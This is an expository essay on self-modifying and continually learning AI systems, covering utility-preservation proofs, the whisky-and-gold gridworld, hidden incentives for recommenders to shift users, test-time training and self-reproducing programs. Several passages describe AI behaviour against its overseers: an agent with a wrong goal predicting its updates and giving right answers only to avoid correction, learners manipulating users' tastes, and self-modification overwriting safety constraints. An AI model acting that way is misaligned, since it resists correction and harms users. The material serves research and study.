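Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result for an agent that judges every possible change by its present utility function. Such an agent will never choose to replace its policy, and so will not replace the utility function behind it. The proof is by contradiction. If a different policy were strictly better at some point, it would have to be worth strictly more than the present one after at least one possible next observation. But the present policy, by definition, responds to every observation with the best available combination of action and successor policy, so no other policy can be worth more.

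The proposition assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its current policy in a tie, such as the ignorant agent's 1.2 against 1.2. Everitt and colleagues later showed that realistic agents make only essentially harmless modifications however they break ties, so the assumption isn't needed for them. Hibbard also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. If an opponent could read the chess agent's program and always resigned to agents with a constant utility function, switching to one would win games and so score higher under the original utility function. The discount γ must also stay constant, because an agent that comes to weigh the near future more heavily as it approaches may disagree with its own later choices, which gives it a reason to bind itself in advance.

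Both proofs also assume an agent that finds the best action every time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops this assumption and considers agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future wrongly. The option to self-modify is harmless for a perfect agent, but it can make an imperfect agent's performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned. Any real learning system has at least some of these imperfections, so the theorems are better read as describing what an ideal agent would prefer than as predicting what deployed systems will do.

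Hibbard explains that an agent can learn to make better predictions even though, under his proposition, it never changes its policy. An agent cannot use its present model of the world to forecast the benefit of a more accurate one, because the forecast would inherit the present model's errors. It improves the model by looking back at what has happened, a step his framework already includes. The agent keeps the same standard for judging outcomes as its model changes.

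### Which value function a gradient learner resembles

For the same reason, ordinary online learning does not count as self-modification in Everitt and colleagues' model. They say this explicitly of Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. They define a policy as a rule that maps the whole history to an action, so the learning is already part of the policy. For example, the one-weight model follows a single fixed rule for x = 2, which is to predict 2 at first, 2.4 after seeing the correct answer of 3 once, and 2.64 after seeing it twice. This matches the critic's view that an online learner with a fixed update rule is only running its program.

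The three value functions are still useful for comparison. A gradient step on the present loss ignores losses on later cases and the effect of the learner's current output on future data. A learner that updates this way most resembles the ignorant agent, because its objective stays fixed and its updates don't account for what it will become. Unlike the ignorant agent, which makes a wrong forecast, the simple gradient learner makes no forecast at all.

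Some proxy signals make a learner more like the hedonistic agent. If the update rule rewards a model for confidence in its own predictions, the updated weights produce the score used to judge the update. Weights that made the model fully confident in every prediction would score perfectly, much as the hedonistic agent would if it adopted a utility function that always returns 1. The resemblance is partial because the scoring formula stays fixed and the model does not plan the update.

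The position is different if training rewards results over several updates. Suppose an output z on the first case affects the next weight, w₁, and training minimises the sum of the losses on two cases. The effect of z on the second loss is then

(change in the second loss per unit of w₁) × (change in w₁ per unit of z).

Training that uses only the first loss omits this term. Including it makes training favour outputs that lead to useful updates. SEAL already works somewhat like this, since its outer loop selects self-edits by their effect on the next version, though it accounts for only one update ahead.

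### The whisky and gold experiment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether learning agents would avoid an action that damages their own later behaviour. The agent moves around a small grid, losing 1 point per step, and earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode. On the way is a flask of whisky worth 5 points. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its actions that the program picks at random, from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent also receives a signal indicating whether it has drunk the whisky, so it could learn to behave differently afterwards.

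Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a deep-learning agent that was recent at the time, for a million steps each. They ran 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter. The version with the Q-learning update learned to drink the whisky, while the one with the Sarsa update learned to walk around it.

The cause is how each update estimates what follows an action. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action at the next step, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took. Suppose the gold is six steps away with or without the whisky, and a drunk agent takes 40 steps to reach it. If we ignore a sober agent's random actions, avoiding the whisky is worth 50 − 6 = 44. Q-learning favours the whisky because it values drinking at 5 + 50 − 6 = 49, as though the agent would still walk straight to the gold. Sarsa learns the true value, 5 + 50 − 40 =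 15.

In Everitt and colleagues' terms, Q-learning behaves like the ignorant agent and Sarsa roughly like the realistic one, although Sarsa does not predict its own modification. The Sarsa agent drank the whisky many times in training, did badly, and came to assign a low value to the squares that led there. This worked because the environment reset after every episode and undid the damage. A deployed system whose bad updates persist does not get these resets.

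Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy algorithms such as Sarsa learn the value of the behaviour they are following, while off-policy ones such as Q-learning learn the value of the best behaviour. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this explanation is not quite right, because the difference depends on whether the quantity the algorithm optimises includes the actions actually carried out. Langlois and Everitt reran the task on a smaller grid, with drunken actions biased away from the goal, and added an on-policy variant that they call virtual Sarsa. It estimates future reward from the action its policy would have picked, even when the environment substituted another. Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, like Q-learning. Ordinary Sarsa avoided it, and so did an evolution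 strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward.

Langlois and Everitt also point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the experimenter drew the agent's boundary differently. If the algorithm learns from the action the policy proposed and treats the random substitute as part of the environment, then drinking is like entering a region where moves often fail, and Q-learning can learn to avoid such regions. In this case, what the agent learns depends on whether the experimenter describes the whisky's effect as damage to the agent or as a hazard of the environment.

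The task is still used to test language-model agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in a test suite. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) makes it harder by describing the whisky only as an "item" worth 5 points, so an agent has to learn from experience that the item interferes with its later actions.

### Hidden incentives to shift one's own data

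The designers of the whisky experiment wanted the agent to take later effects into account, but designers of recommenders often don't want this. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning its users' tastes, but also by changing those tastes or driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learners adopt the last two strategies, which are unwanted. Both cause auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for such a shift present if the shift would improve performance. They call it revealed if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would learn to cause the shift, and hidden if it would not. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the task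 is too hard.

They built two very simple tests. In one, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average 0, with squared error as the loss. If its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number has no randomness on the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now but removes the first number's variance from the next round's loss, so it lowers the total whenever that variance is greater than 0.25. The intended answer is 0 for both. Ordinary gradient descent converges to it, because each step moves the second prediction towards the average of the data and doesn't include the effect on the next round's loss.

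The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to value only the current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, that indicates it is responding to the incentive to influence the future.

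Learners without an outer loop passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. It periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The loss and reward stayed the same, and each learner was still optimized only for the present, but in large populations the learners often failed. A learner that had happened to cooperate was already receiving higher rewards for it when the outer loop compared scores, so the loop copied its weights to other learners.

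A longer time horizon does not fully explain the failures, because they also occurred when the outer loop acted after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that in that case selection favours cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to score 0 where a habitual defector scores −0.5. Q-learning failed in a similar way without an outer loop. In three of five runs it continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time, although its settings gave no weight to future rewards. An observer therefore cannot infer foresight from behaviour alone, even when the behaviour looks like an investment in the future.

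Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices altered both users' interests and who kept using the service. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the users faster and their interests more overall. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%. Because the researchers built the mechanisms of change into the simulation, it cannot show how strong the effect is on a real platform. It does show that an outer loop can strengthen the effect while the official measure of performance stays the same.

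The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to another. This reduced failures in the two simple tests to nearly the level of plain learners, though under one combination of settings the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in the recommender simulation.

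These results bear on deployed systems because companies also select among versions. A company runs an outer loop if it tests several continually learning recommenders for a week, each on its own group of users, and keeps the one with the most revenue. Such a loop could favour a version that made its users more predictable. This effect would be hard to isolate, since users' habits also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) begins to develop a theory for cases where both kinds of change occur, including conditions under which repeated retraining keeps up with them.

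### Whether continued learning corrects a wrong goal

A model can finish training with the wrong goal and still behave well if that goal and the intended one lead to the same outputs on every training case. AI safety researchers disagree about whether online learning would then correct the goal.

On the optimistic view, much of the danger of a wrong goal comes from the gap between training and use, and continued learning closes that gap. A small example illustrates the case for this view. A model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the right answer is always x₁. In training, x₁ and x₂ were always equal, so the weights (0, 1) made no errors even though they track x₂ instead of x₁. In use, the model then receives a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and predicts 3 when the right answer is 1. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step moves the weights to (−0.2, 0.4), which gets this case exactly right. The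 model is now wrong on the familiar case x₁ = x₂ = 1, for which it predicts 0.2. But if both sorts of case keep arriving with right answers, further steps move the weights towards (1, 0), the correct rule, whereas a frozen model would repeat the original mistake indefinitely.

Sceptics answer that learning online for a thousand steps and then acting is equivalent to training for a thousand steps and then deploying, so continued learning should offer no more protection than extra training. If x₁ and x₂ go on agreeing, the loss stays at zero and no number of updates will change the wrong rule. Online learning also takes place in the world instead of in a sandbox, so the correction comes after the mistake, which doesn't help if the mistake is irreversible. Some add, by analogy, that natural selection never stopped acting on humans, yet people still pursue many goals other than leaving descendants,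 partly because their environment changed faster than selection could respond.

The claimed equivalence holds if the data are the same, but often they would not be. The developer may have been unable to collect the case with x₂ = 3 before release. If so, online learning fixes an error that more of the old training would not have fixed. The point about irreversible mistakes still holds. We can expect continued learning to correct errors that are survivable, produce a usable signal, and recur often enough for the correction to matter.

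Foresight would weaken even this correction. A realistic agent with the wrong goal would consider being corrected a worse outcome, just as the chess agent would. If it could predict its updates, it might give the right answer wherever an error would trigger one, keeping the training loss at zero and its goal unchanged. Gradient descent on the present loss does not itself reward such planning. But a large model may have learned to plan during earlier training, and then we could not tell from its simple online update rule whether it takes its updates into account.

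Updates could also damage a goal that was right at release. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning, warns that many existing techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model. Developers usually do safety training last so that it has the final influence on the weights, but in a system that keeps learning, every online update comes after it.

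## How gradient updates work without a representation of the self

An agent that steers its own updates has to predict them, so it needs some description of itself. The one-weight model has none, yet a single gradient step improved its answer at x = 2. Large networks learn by the same procedure, applied to every weight.

### What a self-representation would be

In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out what it takes for a program to describe itself, which they called computational reflection. An ordinary program can inspect its data but not the process that runs it. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) presented 3-LISP, a language he built in which a program can inspect and change that process too. Smith required a program's description of itself to be causally connected to what it describes, because any general-purpose computer can simulate itself without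 the simulation having any effect on it. His example is a canoeist who capsizes and works out that he should lean downstream when leaving an eddy. To work this out, the canoeist has to remember what he did just before he fell in, and the analysis is useful only if it changes how he paddles afterward.

*Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (Maes, 1987) defines a system as causally connected to its domain if a change in either the domain or the system's internal representation of it produces the corresponding change in the other. For example, a program that steers a robot arm might store the arm's position. If somebody pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves there. A reflective system is causally connected to itself. Its self-representation consists of the structures that represent aspects of the system, which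 it can use to answer questions about itself and act on itself.

A training program can read and overwrite every weight of a model without having any description of what the weights do. In the small model that predicts a times b times x, for example, the program can read that a = 2 and b = 0.5 without having the description "this model repeats its input." Here multiplying the two weights is enough to work out the description, but nobody can do the same for billions of weights. Smith makes a similar point about languages that let a program read the structures of its own implementation, which he considers only a partial and inelegant substitute for reflection. He argues that a system can reflect on itself only through a theory of itself, with concepts such as the "environment" in which a LISP program looks up its variables. A list of weights doesn't supply the concepts for such a theory.

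A chatbot may have learned to describe itself. Suppose it correctly tells users that it is bad at long division. If an update fixes its long division, it may still say that it is bad at it, and training it to say that it is good at long division may not improve its arithmetic. By Maes's test, this description lacks the causal connection. The update procedure also doesn't use the description.

### Backpropagation, one weight at a time

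In a network with several layers, most weights affect the output only through other weights. Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating the gradients for all the weights in one pass. A network with two hidden units shows how it works. Each hidden unit multiplies the input x by its own weight, u₁ or u₂, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies the two outputs, h₁ and h₂, by the weights v₁ and v₂ and adds the products to get its prediction.

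Let u₁ = 0.5, u₂ = 1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.5. For x = 2, the hidden units output 1 and 2, and the prediction is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The right answer is again 3, so the error is −1 and the loss is 0.5.

The training program now works backwards from the error. A small increase in v₂ raises the prediction by h₂ = 2 times as much, so the gradient for v₂ is the error times h₂, or −2. The second hidden unit affects the prediction through v₂, so its error signal is the error times v₂, or −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The gradient for the first-layer weight u₂ is this signal times the input, or −0.5 × 2 = −1. With a step size of 0.1, the whole update is as follows.

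| Weight | Value entering the connection | Error signal where the connection ends | Gradient | Weight before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | h₁ = 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 → 1.1 |
| v₂ | h₂ = 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
| u₁ | x = 2 | −1 × v₁ = −1 | −2 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
| u₂ | x = 2 | −1 × v₂ = −0.5 | −1 | 1 → 1.1 |

The hidden units now output 1.4 and 2.2, and the network predicts 3.08. Its loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.003.

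Each gradient in the table is the product of two numbers, the value entering a connection and the error signal at its far end. The calculation is local in that sense, although the error signal first passes back through the later weights. Adding more layers only repeats the calculations in the last two rows.

Nothing in the calculation identifies the network or what it is for. The program would make the same four changes whether the network forecast temperatures or the value of advertisements. The calculation also has no record of what the network can already do. At x = 1, the network predicted 1 before the step and predicts 1.54 after it. If 1 was right, the step made a correct prediction wrong, and the program never calculated the prediction at x = 1. Suppose the network had a third hidden unit with an incoming weight of −1. For x = 2 this unit outputs 0, so both its gradients are 0 and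 its weights don't change, whether the unit is essential for negative inputs or useless.

### Why a step on one case can help others

If each update only fixed the case that produced it, online learning would amount to memorising. A short derivation shows when the effect spreads. Write g₁ for the list of gradients on the case used for the update, g₂ for the list on some other case, and η for the step size. The step changes each weight by −η times its entry in g₁. For a small step, each of these changes alters the second loss by the size of the change times the weight's entry in g₂. Adding up over all weights gives

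change in the second loss ≈ −η × (g₁ · g₂).

The term in brackets is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If it is positive, which is called gradient alignment, the step that lowers the first loss also lowers the second, at least if the step is small enough.

The one-weight model shows how accurate the approximation is. Its gradient at x = 2 was −2, and the step took w from 1 to 1.2. The effect at x = 1 depends on the right answer there.

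| Right answer at x = 1 | Gradient there | Inner product | Predicted change in loss | Actual loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 → 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.04 | 0.02 → 0.08 |

In every row the loss ends up 0.02 higher than the formula predicts. The formula treats the gradient as constant during the step, but the loss curves upwards, which adds half the square of the weight change, ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. When alignment is weak, this added loss can exceed the predicted drop. With a right answer of 1.05, the inner product is 0.1 and the formula predicts a drop of 0.01, but the loss rises by 0.01. A step size of 0.02 would have lowered the loss, because the added loss shrinks with the square of the step size, while the predicted drop shrinks only in proportion to it.

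For models that weight and add their inputs, the inner product of two cases' gradients equals the first error times the second error times the overlap between the two inputs. So training on one case helps with another if the model errs in the same direction on both and the inputs overlap. In the model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no overlap, so training on one doesn't change the prediction for the other. A deep network can create overlap in its hidden layers. Two sentences with no words in common may activate many of the same units, and then correcting the model's error on one carries over to the other. The training program doesn't need a list of related cases to produce this effect.

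### When a proxy signal points the right way

In use, the right answer is often missing, and the update has to follow a proxy signal. The same formula then tells us what the proxy must be like. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the work that gave test-time training its name, proved a version of this with a guarantee attached. Let the main loss be the one that matters and the proxy loss be one the system can calculate without the right answer. The theorem assumes that

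- the main loss is differentiable and convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights;
- the main loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in the weights;
- neither gradient is ever longer than G;
- on the case in question, the inner product of the two gradients is greater than some positive number ε.

One gradient step on the proxy loss, with step size ε/(βG²), then lowers the main loss on that case.

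The proof adds the cost of the curve to the earlier approximation. Smoothness limits this cost to ½β times the squared length of the step, so

change in the main loss ≤ −η × (inner product) + ½ × β × η² × G².

With the stated step size, the first term is below −ε²/(βG²) and the second is half as large with the opposite sign, so the main loss falls by at least ε²/(2βG²). Sun and colleagues give a longer argument that uses convexity. This calculation doesn't need convexity, so it can apply to deep networks, whose losses aren't convex. Smoothness is still a strong assumption for such a network, and if β is very large, the guaranteed decrease is tiny.

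The one-weight model can illustrate both losses. We use x = 2 with answer 3 as the proxy case and x = 1 with answer 2 as the main case. Between w = 1 and w = 2, β is 1 and neither gradient exceeds 2. The inner product at w = 1 is 2, so we can set ε as close to 2 as we like. The step size and the guaranteed drop in the main loss are then both almost 0.5, and the entire main loss is 0.5. A step size of exactly 0.5 takes w to 2, where the model gets the main case right. Its prediction for the proxy case is now 4, which is no better than before, so the proxy loss alone would not have shown that the step helped.

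The theorem explains why a proxy works when it does, but in practice it can't certify an individual update. Calculating the inner product requires the gradient of the main loss, which depends on the right answer, and a deployed system that had the right answer could have trained on it directly.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea on image recognition. They trained a network to name the object in a picture and to identify whether the picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with both tasks sharing the early layers. Given a new picture, the program rotates it by a known angle, takes gradient steps on the shared layers to lower the rotation loss, and then names the object. The standard version takes ten steps for each picture and restores the old weights afterwards. The online version takes one step per picture and keeps the new weights, which makes the update persistent.

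The comparison is fair because the frozen model had the same training on both tasks. On pictures degraded by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at the highest severity, the online version often beat the frozen model by more than 10 percentage points, and it never did worse by more than 0.2 points. On a new version of the original test, collected by other researchers, the standard version cut the error rate from 16.7% to 15.9%, a difference of 16 pictures out of 2,000.

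The researchers had the right answers, so they could also measure alignment. Across 75 test sets, one for each kind of damage at each of five severities, alignment correlated strongly with improvement, at 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. Each point is an average over a whole test set, so the result is about which kinds of damage the method can handle, and individual pictures may well have shown the opposite pattern.

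On video frames, updating the model did not improve accuracy on airplanes, for which the proxy task was uninformative. Accuracy rose from 15.5% with the frozen model to 21.6% with the standard version on dogs, and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but stayed at 70.2% on airplanes. Most of the airplane pictures had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation, and even a person often can't tell which way is up when an airplane is against plain sky. The network doesn't have to look at the airplane to learn from the task in either case.

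### Gains in language models

Text provides a better proxy, because the next word in a document is the correct answer to the model's prediction task. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) traces the idea of using this signal during use to dynamic evaluation, a method by Krause and colleagues that adapts all of a language model's parameters to the text it is processing. The literature has since grown quickly. A survey by Chen and colleagues covers 87 papers on test-time training and related methods. They describe one method that builds a training objective for each query and corrects misconceptions that a frozen model repeats however many times it reconsiders its answer.

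*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports the clearest recent numbers. The method adds fast weights to already released models and updates them on the text of the prompt, with the model's own internal state at the next word as the target. It was tested on four models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. RULER tests models on texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and there the method improved all four by 2.9 to 4.1 points over the released versions. None of the competing methods improved every model. On LongBench-v2, which asks questions about long real documents, Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.6 points and Mistral-7B gained 3.7, and the models did not lose common sense or general knowledge.

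Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, report gains for a model with 4 billion parameters on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Earlier methods trained the fast weights to reconstruct their input, and Feng and colleagues attribute part of those methods' difficulty to this being a poor proxy for the model's task, next-word prediction. They derive their own objective from that task, which fits the alignment account well. But according to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, the method also trains the whole model to use its updates, so a comparison with the original model measures that extra training as well.

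Learning a text can also be confused with merely remembering it. If the model's context holds only the last 2,000 tokens, an update on earlier passages may help simply by restoring information that a longer context would have kept available. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, which tests gradient adaptation on open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, therefore includes a control comparing 2,000 tokens of context with 32,000. It also cites proofs that one family of test-time training is equivalent to a form of attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses information from its context. A further gradient step should add little to models built that way.

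Similar updates seem to help agents. The method in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) selects informative test cases, generates and filters training data for them, and makes a small, temporary weight change. This improves results on agent benchmarks. SEAL's self-edits also raised accuracy, and they describe the passage to be learned rather than the model.

The update procedures in these experiments never used a description of the model's abilities, which is good evidence that an update can help without one. But most of the changes were temporary, and the gains were on the text or task at hand. Whether a system can keep improving by retaining one update after another is a separate and disputed question.

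### Improving without a gradient

Some methods use even less information. A program can change the weights at random, measure the loss, and keep the change if the loss fell. Starting from w = 1, with x = 2 and a right answer of 3, it might try 0.9 and 1.1. The losses are 0.72 and 0.32, so it keeps 1.1. Four more steps of the same size bring the weight to 1.5, where the loss is zero. The program never calculates a derivative or uses the fact that the model multiplies its input by a weight, so it would also work on a model whose internal structure was hidden, as long as it could change the weights and measure the loss.

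Searching for improvements through random weight changes is very inefficient in a large network. In a model with n weights, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n. With a million weights, a small random step in the better of two opposite directions gains roughly a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length. Evolution strategies improve on this by combining the results of many random changes, but each change still requires running the model.

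Trial and error has one advantage over a gradient step because its score can cover anything that happens during the trial. The evolution strategy in the whisky experiment learned to avoid the flask this way, without predicting what drinking would do to the agent. A system can therefore take the consequences of its own changes into account without representing itself, provided that somebody lets those consequences happen and counts them in the score. This requires some trial versions to be damaged.

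### Whether the gradient is an implicit self-representation

One might object that the gradient itself describes the system. It shows how the loss would change if each weight changed. The program calculates the gradient from the network itself, so it is up to date, and then uses it to change the network. This looks a lot like causal connection. Maes also includes self-modification "in learning systems" among her examples of reflective computation.

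Her account of procedural reflection seems to strengthen the objection. In most of the reflective languages she surveys, the self-representation is the program that runs the system, so it can't become inaccurate. She contrasts this with declarative reflection, in which the system holds separate statements about itself, such as that it must finish within a certain time. She regards the two as ends of a continuum. If a running program can be its own representation, perhaps a network together with its backward pass can too.

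We can test this by comparison with the robot arm. Changing the arm's stored position moves the arm to match, so the stored position is true of the arm afterwards. If we change the gradient in the one-weight model from −2 to −4 before the program applies it, the weight moves to 1.4 instead of 1.2. But the true gradient at 1.4 is (2.8 − 3) × 2 = −0.4, not −4. The altered number affected the system without becoming true of it, so it behaved like an instruction rather than a self-representation in Maes's sense.

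The gradient also gives the training program very limited information about the model. It measures how one loss on one batch of data would respond to tiny changes near the present weights, and the program usually discards it after the step. It doesn't show what the model does on other inputs, or what would happen if the weights moved a long way. A procedurally reflective program has far more to work with, since it can examine its own state, alter it and resume from there.

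The objection is partly right, because the gradient contains a lot of accurate information about the system and could be called an implicit self-representation. But random trial and error can improve a model without a gradient, using only a score. If the score also counted as a self-representation, so would a thermostat's temperature reading, and the term would no longer distinguish systems that can reason about their own changes from those that can't. Defining a self-representation more narrowly, as something the system can consult to predict or choose its changes, keeps that distinction.

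### What the update leaves out

Computing a gradient step does not involve predicting its side effects. For example, a step computed at x = 2 could make the model's output worse at x = 1. An engineer can add x = 1 to the loss, or check it after each step, but first has to think of that case and obtain the right answer for it.

The update is also computed from whatever target is supplied, even if that target is wrong. If a user reports that the right answer at x = 2 is 1 instead of 3, the gradient becomes +2 and the weight drops to 0.8. The arithmetic is the same, and the loss measured against the reported answer still falls, whether the 1 was a mistake, a joke or an attack.

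The procedure also doesn't determine when to stop. Steps shrink as the loss approaches its minimum, but they don't disappear if the examples conflict. Suppose half the users want 2 at x = 2 and half want 3, in alternation. The best single weight is w = 1.25. With a step size of 0.1, the weight eventually swings between about 1.19 and 1.31 for as long as the updates continue. Somebody has to shrink the step size or switch the updates off. To save computation, Sun and colleagues suggest updating only when the proxy loss is above a threshold. In preliminary tests, this rule skipped updates on about 80% of the pictures with little effect on accuracy, because the remaining 20% included most of the mistakes. The rule uses a fixed threshold and no self-description, but the researchers had to choose the threshold.

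Lin and colleagues conclude from limitations like these that a fixed update rule is the wrong basis for systems that learn in use. They argue that such a rule provides no way to reason about failures, decide which part of the system should change, or revise the update strategy itself. They replace it with an agent that diagnoses a failure, plans an edit to the system's tools or stored knowledge, and keeps the edit only if it passes tests. On 50 tasks in a simulated world of apps, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 32% to 64%, while a method that stores past workflows reached 46%. Removing the tests reduced performance more than removing the diagnosis or the planning.

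Those results support diagnosis and testing as a way to change tools and notes. They don't show that gradient updates would have done worse, because the experiments include no method that updates weights. The three limitations are also easier to separate from self-representation than the argument suggests. Lin and colleagues' verifier runs a candidate edit and checks the outcome, and an engineer could test a weight update from plain backpropagation in a similar way.

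## Whether lasting self-improvement needs a self-representation

A gradient step can improve a model that has no description of itself. It is less clear whether such a model could keep improving without outside help, with each retained change building on the last. Zhang and colleagues argue that it could not, because a system has to be able to simulate itself and predict the effects of its changes. Below some critical level of this ability, they argue, its self-improvement plateaus or reverses. They take the idea of a critical level from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself.

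### Von Neumann's threshold

Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have descendants that are just as complex, and sometimes more so. Von Neumann concluded that machines above a minimum size can do the same, but that below it each machine builds a simpler one and the line degenerates. He had no precise definition of complexity and loosely described it as the potential to do things, but he was sure that the threshold had to do with self-reproduction.

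His design for a self-reproducing machine has a constructor, which uses loose parts to build whatever a blueprint describes, a copier, which duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller, which runs the other two. The machine also carries a blueprint of these three components. When the machine reproduces, the controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and then attaches the other copy to the new machine. Because the copier duplicates the blueprint, the blueprint doesn't need to describe itself, which would lead to an infinite regress.

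Suppose the blueprint also describes a part of the machine that does some unrelated job. Random damage to the description of the constructor, copier or controller tends to leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but all later generations inherit damage to the description of the extra part, and selection can spread the change if it happens to be useful. A machine above the threshold can therefore improve over generations even though nothing in it chooses the changes.

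### A program that has its own text

Programs can use the same trick to print their own text. They can't do this by storing a full copy of themselves, since the copy would be as long as the whole program. But consider these instructions to a person:

Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who obeys the first sentence will write out exactly this pair of sentences. The quoted sentence works like the blueprint because the writer uses it twice, once for the new instruction and once for the new quotation. Programmers call a program built this way a quine.

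Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, generalizes this. For any procedure f that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of a program, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). For example, if f(x) is the program "print x", then e prints its own text. The proof gives a method for constructing e.

1. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, treats the output as a program, and runs that program.
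2. Let v be the program that turns any text u into f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v). Then e runs v on v's own text, which gives f(d(v)), and d(v) is e. So e runs f(e).

A programmer can therefore write any program as if it had access to its own text. Zhang and colleagues use this to construct a self-improving program. They choose f so that f(x) simulates x for a limited number of steps, scores the record of the simulation, and outputs a modified version of x. The theorem then gives a program that does all this to its own text. Without the step limit, f would never finish simulating a program that runs forever, so it would never reach the scoring.

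A miniature version might contain the weight 1, the test case x = 2 with right answer 3, and a line that adds 0.1 to the weight if the simulated prediction is too low. The program simulates itself, gets a prediction of 2, and outputs its own text with the weight changed to 1.1. When this successor runs, it outputs a text with a weight of 1.2. Ordinary training could also raise the weight, but the self-simulating program has access to the line that adds 0.1 as well, and a more elaborate version could replace 0.1 with 0.2. In Pu and colleagues' terms, it can revise its way of learning as well as what it has learned.

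### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a program can turn itself into any other program through a finite chain of modifications. It can even replace the machinery that does the modifying, by storing the new machinery as data, handing control to it, and then overwriting the old machinery. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows only what the program could become, which includes terrible programs as well as good ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety constraint written into the program's own text is not guaranteed to survive, so a binding constraint would have to be stored where the program cannot write.

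A second theorem is about what complete directed self-modification requires. A system has this ability if it can write any content at any place in its own text, leave the rest unchanged, and still be able to do so afterwards. The changes are directed if the system computes them itself, which rules out random damage and edits by an outsider.

1. A system that can make any edit can make the empty edit, which changes nothing.
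2. The result of the empty edit is the system's complete text, so the system can produce its complete text.
3. Nobody supplies this text from outside, and a finite system cannot store a literal copy of its whole text as one of its parts.
4. Therefore the system stores a description of its working body and has an interpreter that expands it, as a quine does.

The definition needs a small correction, because no system can make every possible edit to itself and still be able to modify itself. For example, a system that overwrote its whole text with blanks would lose that ability. If the definition covers only edits that preserve the ability, the argument still holds, because the empty edit, which changes nothing, is one of them.

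The second step is more doubtful because it assumes that a system modifies itself by writing out a complete successor, which Zhang and colleagues adopt as an axiom. A program that edits itself in place needs only an address and a value. It can change the number at address 7 to 1.2 without producing or even reading anything stored elsewhere, and it can leave itself unchanged by doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues could reply that a computer that gives a program access to its own memory is supplying the program's text from outside. This reply would preserve the theorem, but the theorem would then have little bearing on ordinary computers, where a training program can read and write a model's weights directly.

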